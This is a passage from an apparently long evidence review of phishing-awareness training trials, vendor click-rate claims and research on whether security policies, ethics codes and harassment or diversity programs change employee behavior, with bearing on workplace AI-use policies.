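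People were not randomly assigned to finish their lessons, so these results don't prove that interactive lessons work and static ones backfire. Ho and colleagues warn that finishers may differ from non-finishers in other ways, such as being more willing to follow security rules. But they also give a reason to think the interactive lessons taught something. If finishers were just more careful, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not.

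This argument is weaker than it looks. People had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson but only had to scroll down and click a button to finish a static page, so finishing the interactive version may have been a better sign of a conscientious employee. The randomized comparison, between people assigned to different lessons, shows almost no difference, with all four trained groups averaging about 12% across the lures. However, so few people finished that even a real benefit of interactive lessons would barely move those averages.

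Hydari and colleagues found similar patterns in their university records from 2016 to 2020, although theirs was not a randomized trial. People who clicked on a simulated phishing email and were shown a lesson tended to click again, and this tendency was stronger among those who engaged with the lesson than among those who dismissed it. Lesson pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove the tendency. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email, which is a standard format among vendors, made it slightly stronger. But there were only 17 campaigns, each with its own email and lesson page, so it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

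Researchers had noticed the reading problem long before. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three tailored emails in 2011 to 1,359 employees of an organization based in Washington, DC. The first, about changes to the recipient's timecard, fooled 60% of them. Employees had already been randomly assigned to five groups, which determined what they saw if they clicked. The control group saw a short notice that they had fallen for a phishing email. The other four groups saw a lesson that marked the warning signs in color. Each group's version stressed either gains or losses, to either the reader or coworkers.

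Among people who clicked on the first email, 34% of those who got a lesson also clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those who got only the notice. The difference was not significant, and neither was the effect of the wording. Many people had closed the page without reading it, and some worried that it was part of the attack. That worry was reasonable, because security courses tell people to close strange pages that open after they click on a suspicious link. According to Vanderbilt University, the trial's conclusion was that immediate feedback does not reduce clicks or increase reporting if nobody reads it.

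### When trained staff did worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the participants saw a training page if they fell for one, while the rest received no training page.

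The trained half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the untrained half on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). The trained half also went on to take a larger number of dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the fake site (2,730 against 2,155). These differences are too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers suggest that the lesson did harm by giving people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. People who thought the page had just stopped a real attack would have had little reason to be more careful. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

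Ho and colleagues suggest that the format may be part of the reason, since the page in that trial was static and people who completed several static lessons at UC San Diego Health also did worse. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the groups assigned to static lessons there still clicked less than the control group. The two trials also differed in employer, country, lures and timing. Their effects were in opposite directions, but both were small, at about one click per hundred emails in one trial and fewer than two in the other.

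The same company trial also tested warning banners, and their effect makes the training results look even less important. The trial randomly assigned employees to receive simulated emails with no banner at the top, a short banner, or a longer one that gave reasons. The groups were about the same size, but employees without banners clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those with the short banner and 1,289 for those with the longer one. A single line of text therefore cut clicks by almost two thirds. This probably overstates what banners do in ordinary use. The company put them only on the simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In real use, banners also appear on harmless messages, and people may start to ignore them.

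### Learning or being reminded

A lesson after a click both explains how to spot phishing and reminds people that phishing exists. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in a six-week trial with 4,554 employees of a large company in Switzerland. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails. Some of those who typed in a password saw the usual lesson, others got only an email the next morning, and a control group received neither.

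The morning email warned the employee that another failure would lead to mandatory training, and it also went to the employee's manager. It was therefore more than a plain reminder, though researchers often describe the result as showing that a reminder works as well as training.

Among the people who fell for at least one email, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the lesson and 2 of 136 who got the warning email. Both the lesson and the warning significantly reduced repeated password entry compared with the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On clicks alone, only the warning did better than the control group. Because so few people fell for all three emails, the trial is better evidence that both measures had some effect than of how large the effects were.

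Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the content. Their interviews with 25 participants support this. Almost none had gone through the lesson. The few who had done so said they already knew the rules, including people who had fallen for all three emails. They blamed time pressure and the volume of email, and they most valued the periodic nudge to stay alert. But the people who volunteered for interviews may not have been typical, and the trial never tested a reminder by itself. The lesson also gave advice, and the warning included a threat and was copied to the recipient's boss, which could themselves have made people more careful.

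Several attempts to improve on the usual lesson made little difference. A lesson delivered the next morning worked about as well as an immediate one. Rewarding people with a box of chocolates for reporting phishing did not increase reporting. Mandatory training for people who had failed twice did no better than leaving them alone, although that comparison included few people.

If being reminded is what helps, the benefit should fade as the gap between emails grows. The four trials of embedded training roughly fit this pattern:

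| Trial | Typical gap between emails | What untrained people saw after failing | Effect of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | Two weeks or more | Nothing | Fewer repeated password entries |
| Ho and colleagues | One month | An error page | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | Two months | No lesson | About 0.9 points more clicks |
| Caputo and colleagues | Three to four months | A notice that they had been caught | No significant difference |

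Four trials that differ in many other ways can't prove the reminder theory, and it doesn't explain why trained staff did worse in one of them. The 2011 result does fit the theory for another reason. That trial's control group also got a notice, so everyone who clicked got a reminder and only the advice differed, and the advice had no detectable added effect.

If the theory is right, simulated phishing works more as a reminder than as a way to teach a lasting skill. It would help only while people keep noticing it, so employers would have to keep sending the emails and staff would have to keep tolerating them.

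### Courses taken in advance

Most security training is an annual course rather than embedded training. Employees take it whether or not they have clicked on a phishing link, and they usually can't close it within seconds.

UC San Diego Health requires all its staff to take an annual course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group. Instead, they compared people who had taken the course at different times of year. If the course helps but its effect fades, people who have just finished it should click phishing links less often than people who took it ten months ago.

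Staff who had taken the course recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it longer ago. The odds ratio for clicking was 0.998 for each additional 30 days since the course (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, people clicked very slightly less as time passed. Staff who had last finished the course more than a year earlier, and so were overdue, failed about as often as those who had finished it within the last month.

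This comparison is weaker than the randomized one because people who put off the course may differ from those who take it on time. It also could not detect a benefit that never fades, since even overdue staff had taken the course at some point. Such a benefit is unlikely, though, because earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fell back within about five months, and in one case within a month.

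Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, included an untrained group. They randomly assigned staff at a US-based financial technology firm to take a video course with a quiz, the same course plus interactive exercises with sample emails, or no course until after the trial. Each of the 12,511 participants received one simulated phishing email within three months.

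| Group | Participants | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between trained and untrained staff was significant. The untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most of its staff to complete the course for compliance. The results are consistent with trained staff clicking anywhere from about 2 percentage points less often to 3.5 points more often. They rule out a large benefit, but not one as big as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health. This evidence is too weak to support the words "does not work" in the paper's title. The comparison between the two courses is much more reliable, because each had about 6,000 people. It suggests that the exercises added very little.

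*Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), an earlier poster covering about 4,000 people, seems to contradict the paper. In the poster, staff who did interactive exercises reported phishing emails 37% more often than an untrained group and 25% more often than staff who only had lectures. The poster is almost certainly an early analysis of the same trial, since it has the same authors, kind of firm, three groups and method of rating emails, although this is not stated in either document. In the full results, the exercise group reported emails only about 11% more often than the untrained group and 4% more often than the lecture group, and the advantage over the untrained group is no longer significant. Early results from small samples often shrink like this. If the poster describes a separate trial, the larger trial did not reproduce its finding.

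### How hard the emails are

Since lures vary so much, a click rate means little unless you know how hard the email was to detect. NIST developed the Phish Scale to rate this difficulty. Raters count the cues that could give the email away, such as misspellings or an odd web address, and judge how well its premise fits the recipient's work. Emails with few cues and a familiar premise are the hardest to detect.

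At the financial technology firm, people clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis present this as the first large-scale validation of the scale, but their ratings are puzzling. A fake spreadsheet attachment counted as easy and a fake Word attachment as hard, yet both had 14 cues and the same score for premise. Two emails about software vulnerabilities counted as hard despite having 16 and 18 cues and a premise raters considered unlikely. The doubling in clicks confirms that some emails are much more tempting than others, but it is weaker evidence that the scale can identify them in advance.

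The ratings also affect the paper's one hopeful result. Compared with untrained staff, trained staff did worse on easy emails and relatively better on hard ones, and the gap between the groups shifted by more than 9 percentage points. This would matter if it held up, because employers most need help with the hard emails. But if the firm sent the lures in the same proportions to every group, only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email. The result needs another trial because it depends on so few people and on doubtful ratings.

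### What a click leaves out

All five trials measured behavior, the third of the four steps from control to incident, and only in tests. None counted breaches. Doing so would require a very large trial, and an employer that suspected a breach would rightly put stopping it ahead of preserving the control group.

A click is also an imperfect sign of danger. Some people click to inspect a site and then leave. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff entered their credentials in response to only 2.99% of the emails that asked for them, about a quarter of the overall click rate. Some clicks come from security software that opens links to check them. But some real attacks need only a click, because the site itself installs malicious software.

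Click rates also don't measure what employees do next. Someone who clicks and immediately calls the security team may do the firm less harm than someone who deletes the email and tells nobody. In the 15-month company trial, about 10% of reports of simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff also reported real attacks, and the researchers matched these reports to 252 large phishing campaigns against the company. A course that produced faster reports could therefore reduce losses without changing the click rate, but little evidence suggests that ordinary courses do this. The financial technology firm's course had no significant effect on how many people reported, and the trial used too few lures to show whether the course affected how quickly they reported. The trial at UC San Diego Health did not measure reporting.

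In at least three of the trials, participants in the control group had also taken their employer's annual security course. These trials therefore show what another lesson adds for people who have already had several. A first lesson might well do more at a firm that had never taught its staff about phishing, but the trials do not show whether it would.

Most of the lessons tested were standard commercial products or close copies, delivered in the usual way. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that something very different, such as a live instructor who works through each person's misunderstandings, might do much better, though it would have to be affordable for thousands of staff. Their results suggest that employers could also try giving lessons to people who did not click and getting those who did to finish the lesson. Requiring people to finish may not be enough, since the annual course was mandatory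 and showed no benefit.

Phishing emails are also getting harder to recognize. Many courses teach people to look for bad grammar, generic greetings and clumsy formatting, and the Phish Scale counts the same flaws, but language models can write emails without them. Rozema and Davis cite research in which phishing emails written by language models were about as effective as those written by human experts. None of the five trials was designed to test AI-written phishing emails, so their results may overstate the benefit of teaching people to spot mistakes.

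## Why do other studies report that training works?

In a 2023 review of 142 papers on security training, Prümmer and colleagues found that most studies reported a benefit, whatever the topic or teaching method. Opinion is still split, and Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of simulated phishing "hotly-debated". Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured, when they measured it and whom they compared.

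### A year of monthly tests

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most encouraging results from real workplaces. During 2024, more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. In January, before mandatory training began, recipients clicked a link, downloaded a file or submitted information in response to 8.5% of the emails. In the last quarter, the rate averaged 4.2%. The paper reports a 52% fall within six to eight months.

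The program was stricter than those in most of the randomized trials. Anyone who fell for an email had to finish a short course before resuming normal work, so they could not just close the page after a few seconds. New hires had to answer at least eight of ten quiz questions correctly to get access to internal systems.

But the study had no untrained comparison group. The researchers randomly divided staff into 30 groups so that they could vary the emails and keep colleagues from warning each other, but every group got the same training. Several other things changed during the year, and any of them could have caused the fall.

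The emails varied widely in difficulty, fooling between 0% and 36% of recipients. The most successful, a fake notice from the project-management tool Jira, went to two groups. If both received it in January, it would account for more than 2 of that month's 8.5 percentage points. A Black Friday offer fooled only 1.6% of recipients and a holiday gift 2.3%. Each went to ten groups, presumably in November and December, which would have lowered the final quarter's rate.

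Staffing also changed. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on vacation. During hiring periods, new employees were less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful emails. The program may have taught longer-serving staff something, or people may need a few months to learn what a normal company email looks like.

Tóth and colleagues also state that employees who failed once and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But the 70% is roughly the share of people who failed once and never failed again, not a reduction in their risk. Each person received at most ten emails, and 5.1% of all emails succeeded. If the course taught nothing and every email had the same 5.1% chance of fooling anyone, about 78% of those who failed at all would still fail only once, so the 70% is not evidence of learning.

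### What 69 studies add up to

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 69 studies into one estimate. Because the studies used different tests, the researchers expressed each result as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread.

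| Outcome | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behavior | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behavior | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 1.02 means training raises the average by about 10 points. The average trained person outscores about 85% of untrained people. With a d of 0.36, the average trained person does better than about 64% of untrained people. The interval for behavior includes both zero and large values, so the studies are consistent with either no effect or a large effect on what people do.

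The behavior estimate comes from studies that compared separate groups, according to Prümmer's own account of the work, *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog). Some of these studies counted clicks. Others asked participants how they behaved, which probably makes the training look more effective than it is.

By a standard conversion, this estimate (a d of 0.36) corresponds to a fall in clicks from 10% to about 5.5%. The benefit at UC San Diego Health corresponds to a d of less than 0.1, whether calculated from the click rates (just under 14% and about 12%) or from the adjusted odds ratio (0.905). That is much smaller than the meta-analysis's estimate but well inside its interval. The meta-analysis and the large trials therefore don't contradict each other about behavior, unless one assumes that better quiz scores lead to fewer clicks.

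### Volunteers and busy staff

Many of the favorable studies took place in laboratories, often with students. A volunteer in a laboratory knows the study is about security, reads the whole lesson and then looks for fake emails because that is the task. At work, the same person is busy trying to answer email. Researchers who tested an awareness video in 2008 called their results a "best-case" scenario for this reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site.

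*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) is a recent example. In a pilot at an academic institution, people who used the researchers' own training tool averaged 93 on a quiz, compared with 85 for those who took a commercial course and 82 for those with no training. The untrained group already did well, presumably because people taking a quiz about phishing know to be suspicious. The scores don't show who would be suspicious during normal work, when nothing has prompted them to look for phishing.

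An older experiment tested what students did after their lecturer taught them about phishing. The researchers gave each student a "super-secure code" in a sealed envelope to stress its importance. When they later sent a phishing email asking for the code, 32% of the students gave it away. *Do SETA Interventions Change Security Behavior?* (Nwachukwu, Vidgren and colleagues, 2023), a review of 21 studies, cites this as a sign of how difficult effective training is.

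### Changing lures and fading knowledge

Like the study by Tóth and colleagues, two earlier workplace studies had no untrained group. Failure rates fell over time in both, but Ho and colleagues note that weaker lures could explain the fall as well as learning could. A manager with a target can also produce such a fall on purpose. Rozema and Davis warn that firms may reach a click rate of about 2% by sending emails that are much easier to spot than real attacks. Conversely, an employer that makes its emails harder as staff improve may see a flat click rate and wrongly conclude that the lessons do nothing. Comparing trained staff with an untrained group that receives the same emails avoids both errors.

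Results also depend on how soon after training researchers test people. A 2020 study found that people were still better at telling real emails from fake ones four months after training, but not after six, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Researchers who test people the same afternoon, or two weeks later, will record a real but temporary benefit. If the course is annual, staff might go without that benefit for half the year. But fading doesn't explain everything. Staff at UC San Diego Health who had just finished their annual course clicked on phishing emails about as often as those who were overdue for it.

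### Vendors' own figures

The largest reported reductions come from companies that sell training. KnowBe4 reported that the share of employees who fall for its simulated phishing emails starts at 33.1% and drops by 86%, which would leave it below 5%, according to Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025). *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success* explains that KnowBe4 tests staff before any of its training, after 90 days, and after at least a year. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weaknesses as the European study.

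The click rates may be accurate, but the claim that training caused the fall is doubtful. KnowBe4's starting rate was 40.5% at organizations with 10,000 or more employees and 24.6% at those with up to 250, so a change in the mix of customers would move the average even if nobody learned anything. Customers that keep up a program for more than a year may also take security more seriously in other ways.

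KnowBe4 also made the annual course at UC San Diego Health, where an independent team found no sign that people who had taken it recently clicked less often. That is a reason to want a comparison with an untrained group before believing the 86% claim, though it doesn't test the claim directly, because the claim covers a whole program of courses and simulated emails.

### Who gets the lesson

Embedded training can look harmful because only people who click get the lesson, and those people were already more likely to click. A common attempt to correct for this selection can make the lesson look helpful instead.

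Hydari and colleagues show both errors in their university data, which cover 19,341 staff. They estimated how much a click, together with the lesson that it triggers, changes the chance that the same person clicks on the next email. Five methods gave five answers:

| Method | Change in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Compare each person with his or her own average | −8.8 points |
| Adjust for neither personal history nor lasting differences | +11.6 points |
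| Adjust for each person's history of clicks and reports | +9.8 points |
| Adjust for lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Adjust for both | +7.1 points |

The first result is an illusion, although it seems to show that the lesson works very well. For example, an employee might click on two of ten emails at random. For each email she clicked on, she clicked on one of the other nine, or 11%, while for each email she ignored, she clicked on two of the other nine, or 22%. She therefore seems to halve her risk each time she clicks, although nothing about her has changed. The university's staff received about ten emails each on average, so this bias was large.

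The last two rows give Hydari and colleagues' lower and upper bounds on the true increase. They conclude that repeat clicking mostly reflects lasting differences between people, such as in technical skill or job pressure. This follows from the lower bound, where these differences explain almost nine tenths of the simple estimate of 11.6 points. At the upper bound, which is also their preferred estimate, the two adjustments together remove only about four tenths of the simple estimate. The safest reading is that lasting differences matter a great deal and that a click may also make the next one somewhat more likely.

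Neither bound isolates the effect of the lesson, because everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson. The trial at UC San Diego Health isolated that effect by showing some people an error page instead, and it found a small benefit. Both results can be true, because clicking without any bad consequence may make people a little more careless, and the lesson may undo part of that.

A click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points when the page had none of the design features that the researchers coded. Some pages seemed to undo nearly all of this increase. It was 1.3 points when the page focused on emotions or mental shortcuts, and 0.1 when the page also urged people to report suspicious emails. However, the university used the emotional pages only after emails that aroused curiosity, and people who clicked on such emails were less likely to click again anyway.

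Clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no persuasive tactics, and by 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. A firm that varies the tactics in its test emails will therefore record fewer repeat clicks than one that reuses them, regardless of what its training covers.

### Is reporting a better measure than clicking?

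Defenders of training often reply that the trials measure the wrong outcome. Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security objected that the trial at UC San Diego Health looked only at clicks, according to Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly*. MM-ISAC, a security group for mining and metals companies, argues that getting 1% of recipients to report phishing does more good than a click rate below 10%. After one early report, the security team can delete the email from every inbox and block the fake site.

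The 15-month company trial by Lain and colleagues is the best evidence for this argument. The researchers estimated from the speed of the reports that if an attack reached 100 employees of a 1,000-person firm, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for the whole trial, and 68% of their reports were correct. The company had given 21,000 people the reporting button, but software sorted most of the reports, which left the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

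John Wilson, a researcher at the security vendor Fortra, takes the opposite view in its *Help Net Security best funded companies open most phishing attachments*. He considers the click rate the most important measure because a single click can be enough for an attacker. If he is right about the danger, a report prevents the break-in only if it arrives before the first click. At the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied, a report arrived before the first click for 9 of 17 lures. In those cases it typically came about 30 minutes earlier, so a security team that didn't read its reports promptly would often be too late.

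If people report and click equally fast, the chance that a report comes before the first click is roughly the number of reports divided by the total number of reports and clicks. With 10 of each per hundred emails, the chance is 50%, close to what the firm saw. Cutting clicks by 1.7 per hundred, the benefit at UC San Diego Health, raises it to 55%, while doubling reports raises it to 67%. With 1 report and 10 clicks per hundred, it is only 9%, so MM-ISAC's 1% is enough only for a firm that can survive a few early clicks.

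Whether training increases reporting is less clear. According to DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributed to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, the report found that recently trained users reported 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. It also found that each training reduced clicks by only 5% in relative terms. A fourfold increase in reporting would be very valuable, but training may not have caused it. The users weren't randomly assigned to training, and firms that train often may also make reporting easier. When Rozema and Davis assigned training randomly, it had no significant effect on reporting.

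Thanking employees for correct reports may work better than training them. In the 15-month trial, employees who received positive feedback on a correct report went on to report more. However, employees could get that feedback only by spotting a bad email, and the comparison group included people who had only ever reported harmless ones, so the groups differed in more than the feedback.

Early reports also protect others only when many people receive the same attack. If an attacker writes to only one accountant, nobody else can report the message first. Rozema and Davis therefore doubt that reporting speed is very informative about targeted phishing, especially now that language models can write the messages.

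### When training has helped

Training has worked most reliably when it aimed to improve knowledge and people were tested soon afterwards. The best evidence that it reduces clicks comes from the two randomized trials with the shortest gaps between emails, about two weeks to a month. The effects were small or based on few people, and nobody has shown that they last once the emails stop.

Making people finish the lesson could plausibly help, but the evidence is mixed. The European holding company's rate halved after it did this, but it had no untrained group for comparison. In a 2019 study of more than 5,400 health-care employees, described by Cybersecurity Dive, researchers required training for people who had clicked on at least five of 15 emails. Those people continued to click more than their colleagues. Required training may still help people who click only occasionally.

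Nwachukwu and colleagues find that lessons seem to work better when they fit people's jobs and make them take part. In one study they review, employees worked through seven realistic scenarios together in workshops, and their awareness and behavior improved. But they still call knowledge of how to design effective training "primarily anecdotal". Prümmer and colleagues found no teaching method that worked significantly better than the others.

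Training probably helps more when people make mistakes because they don't know something. Employees who fall for phishing often already know the warning signs but were in a hurry. If an employee has never heard that her firm forbids putting supplier contracts into public chatbots, a course is a good way to tell her, though she may still not follow the rule.

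## Do written rules and compliance programs change behavior?

Suppose a firm forbids its staff to paste supplier contracts into public chatbots. For the rule to change what an employee does, she has to know about it, accept that the firm has good reason for it, and be able to follow it and still get her work done. If she would rather ignore it, she also has to expect that someone will notice and that she will face consequences. An employee who agrees with a rule may need no threat, but most policies will cover some people for whom one of these conditions fails.

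Knowledge of the rules is the easiest condition for an employer to fix. Half of UK workers who use AI said they had received no formal guidance or training, according to a Deloitte survey described in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Employers that have given no guidance can probably change some behavior just by telling workers the rules.

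Giving people more information seems to do little to change their behavior. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) combined meta-analyses from fields such as health and the environment to rank ways of changing behavior. Among methods aimed at individuals, improving their knowledge had the least effect, and changing their habits had the most. Among methods that change people's circumstances, legal and administrative sanctions were among the least effective, and making the desired behavior easier was the most effective. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2024) that "a lot of intervening processes" have to happen before people act on what they believe. The exact order may not hold in offices, since getting vaccinated is not much like handling a contract, but the ranking is a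 reason to doubt that a policy consisting of a document and a warning will change behavior.

### Which beliefs go with compliance

Information-security researchers have studied for two decades why some employees follow security policies and others don't. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined 95 papers and sorted the 401 factors they had measured into 17 categories. An earlier, smaller study by the same team (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) covered 25 studies. The 2019 results for ten of the 17 categories are below, grouped by the condition they relate to. Zero means no relationship with compliance, and a negative number means people comply less.

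| Condition | What employees believe or report | Link with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the rule | Complying is a good thing (attitude) | 0.57 |
| | Breaking the rule would be wrong | 0.54 |
| | People around me expect me to comply | 0.54 |
| | Top management is committed to security | 0.47 |
| Being able to follow it | I am capable of complying | 0.38 |
| | Complying costs me time and effort | −0.33 |
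| Expecting a consequence | Someone would detect a violation | 0.41 |
| | I would be punished | 0.33 |
| | The punishment would be severe | 0.11 |
| | I would be rewarded for complying | 0.05 |

Acceptance has the strongest links, and severity of punishment has almost none. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* (2017), another review, likewise found a moderate link for attitude and only weak ones for sanctions. Cram and colleagues infer that managers have limited influence, because rewards and punishments are easy to change while ethics and attitudes are not. But managers can also make detection more likely, show that they take the rule seriously, and make it less of a nuisance to follow, and all three have moderate links in Cram and colleagues' own figures.

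Criminologists have found the same difference between detection and severity in crime. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the harshness of the sentence. An organization that threatens dismissal but doesn't check compliance therefore relies on the weaker deterrent.

Sanctions may deter some violations more than others. In a meta-analysis, Trang and Brendel (2019) found that sanctions had an overall effect on rule-breaking, but that the effect depended on the context and was stronger for malicious acts. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot to save an hour usually means no harm, so she may not think the threat of sanctions applies to her.

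### The excuses people make

People who accept a rule in general can still talk themselves out of it in a particular case, which criminologists call neutralization. *Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied the idea to security policies by asking employees to read short scenarios in which someone broke a policy and say how likely they would be to do the same. The employees also said how far they agreed with various excuses and what punishment or disapproval they would expect.

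The study covered six kinds of excuse. Most are easy to imagine from our employee with the contract:

- Denial of responsibility: nobody explained the rule to me.
- Denial of injury: no harm will come of it.
- Defense of necessity: the meeting is in ten minutes.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the security team doesn't understand my job.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: my team needs this.
- Metaphor of the ledger: I follow every other rule, so I have earned one exception.

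Agreement with the excuses predicted people's answers much better than the sanctions they expected did. This could explain why threats have so little effect, since people with a good excuse don't think they deserve punishment and may not expect it. It also suggests that a policy should address the most likely excuses directly, for example by explaining how a contract can leak from a chatbot and what to do when the approved tool is down.

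But the survey can't show whether the excuses or the violations came first. Someone who has been breaking a rule for months has had time to think of a justification, so the excuses may be a result of the violations as well as a cause. In his dissertation, *Why do employees violate IS security policies?*, Vance (2010) proposed three guidelines for research on deliberate violations and found that no existing study met more than one of them.

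### Stated intentions and what people do

Most of this research is weak because it never observes anyone following or breaking a rule. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 analysis, 21 measured whether people intended to comply. Five measured what the analysis calls "actual" compliance (one study measured both), but they relied on people's own statements that they complied. The scenario survey that Siponen and Vance used is common in the field, according to *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, a later study that asked future auditors whether they would falsify information about a security problem.

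Questionnaires like these can easily produce strong correlations. Someone who ticks "complying with the policy is beneficial" is likely to tick "I intend to comply" a minute later, partly because they want to be consistent and look like a good employee. That may explain much of the 0.57 for attitude.

The choice of question can even reverse a result. In the 2017 analysis, rewards were positively linked with compliance (0.19) in studies that asked whether people comply now, but negatively linked (−0.27) in studies that asked whether they planned to. Results also differed between general and specific policies. The severity of punishment had a link of 0.29 with following "the security policy" in general, but 0.04 with following specific policies, such as those on backups or internet use. For other people's expectations, the link fell from 0.63 to 0.20. An AI usage policy is a specific policy,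 so the lower figures are probably a better guide to whether people will follow it.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments, mostly about health, that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behavior then changed by 0.36, about half as much. A security policy that shifts intentions only a little may therefore not visibly change behavior.

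The 2019 meta-analysis concludes that much of the literature is "plagued by suboptimal theoretical framing". This criticism concerns the theories rather than the measurements, but better theories would not fix a lack of data on what employees do. The studies can still help explain why a rule might fail, but they are poor evidence that any particular policy succeeds.

### Ethics codes, diversity programs and harassment training

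Other compliance research measures outcomes without relying on employees' self-reports. The programs it studies have little to do with AI, but they have the same parts as AI risk programs: a policy, a training course, a complaint channel and someone in charge.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against compliance programs in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Courts and prosecutors can easily see whether a firm has a code and a training course, but not whether the firm takes them seriously. A firm can therefore gain some legal protection from a program that changes nothing, a form of decoupling. Krawiec argued that, as a result, the law deters less misconduct than it should and firms spend heavily on structures that may not work. Her article reviewed existing studies and had no new data, so the strength of her case depends on their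 quality.

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers, tested the assumption behind the US Sentencing Guidelines that compliance programs prevent crime. It compared a group of large companies' ethics codes, communication about ethics, ethics training, and use of ethics in personnel decisions such as promotion with their violations of federal workplace-safety law. Companies with more developed programs did not have fewer violations.

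This is suggestive but not a strong test. An ethics program usually deals with bribes and conflicts of interest, so there is little reason to expect it to affect whether saws have guards. The number of recorded violations also depends on how often inspectors visit. And companies may adopt programs because they have been in trouble, which would hide the programs' benefits.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly had better data for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They combined a survey of when 708 private US workplaces introduced various diversity measures with the workforce figures those workplaces filed each year with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. This let them compare each workplace before and after a change, and with workplaces that had not made the change.

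Diversity training and performance reviews that scored managers on diversity did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The most effective measures made particular people responsible for results, through a diversity committee, a full-time staff member, or a plan with goals that someone had to check. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 12% for Black men, 19% for white women and 27% for Black women. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility this way.

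Workplaces chose whether to adopt these measures, so an employer that appoints a full-time diversity officer may already care more about diversity and might have hired more widely without one. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes lasting differences between employers, but it doesn't rule out that an employer became more committed to diversity and then both appointed the officer and hired more widely as a result. However, if increased commitment alone explained the results, training should also have appeared effective, and it did not.

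Dobbin and Kalev later used similar data on 805 companies over 32 years in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). Harassment is hard to count because most victims never report it, so the researchers used the number of women in management as a proxy. They reasoned that harassed women often quit, so an effective program should help a firm keep them. Many other things also affect that number.

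The results differed by who got the training. After companies introduced harassment training for managers, which taught them to spot trouble and step in, the number of women managers rose. The number fell after companies introduced training for all employees, which mostly listed forbidden behavior, and after they introduced formal grievance procedures. Dobbin and Kalev suggest that courses for everyone treat men as suspects and provoke resentment, and that complaint procedures expose women to retaliation. They didn't observe either reaction directly, and the effects varied with how many women were already managers. Still, the most common parts of a program, a list of prohibitions and a complaint form, may be useless or even harmful.

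For an employer writing an AI policy, the two studies offer better support for giving managers responsibility for how their teams use AI, and the authority to approve tools and change how the work gets done, than for sending every employee the same list of prohibitions. However, nobody has tested this for AI.

### When someone comes to check

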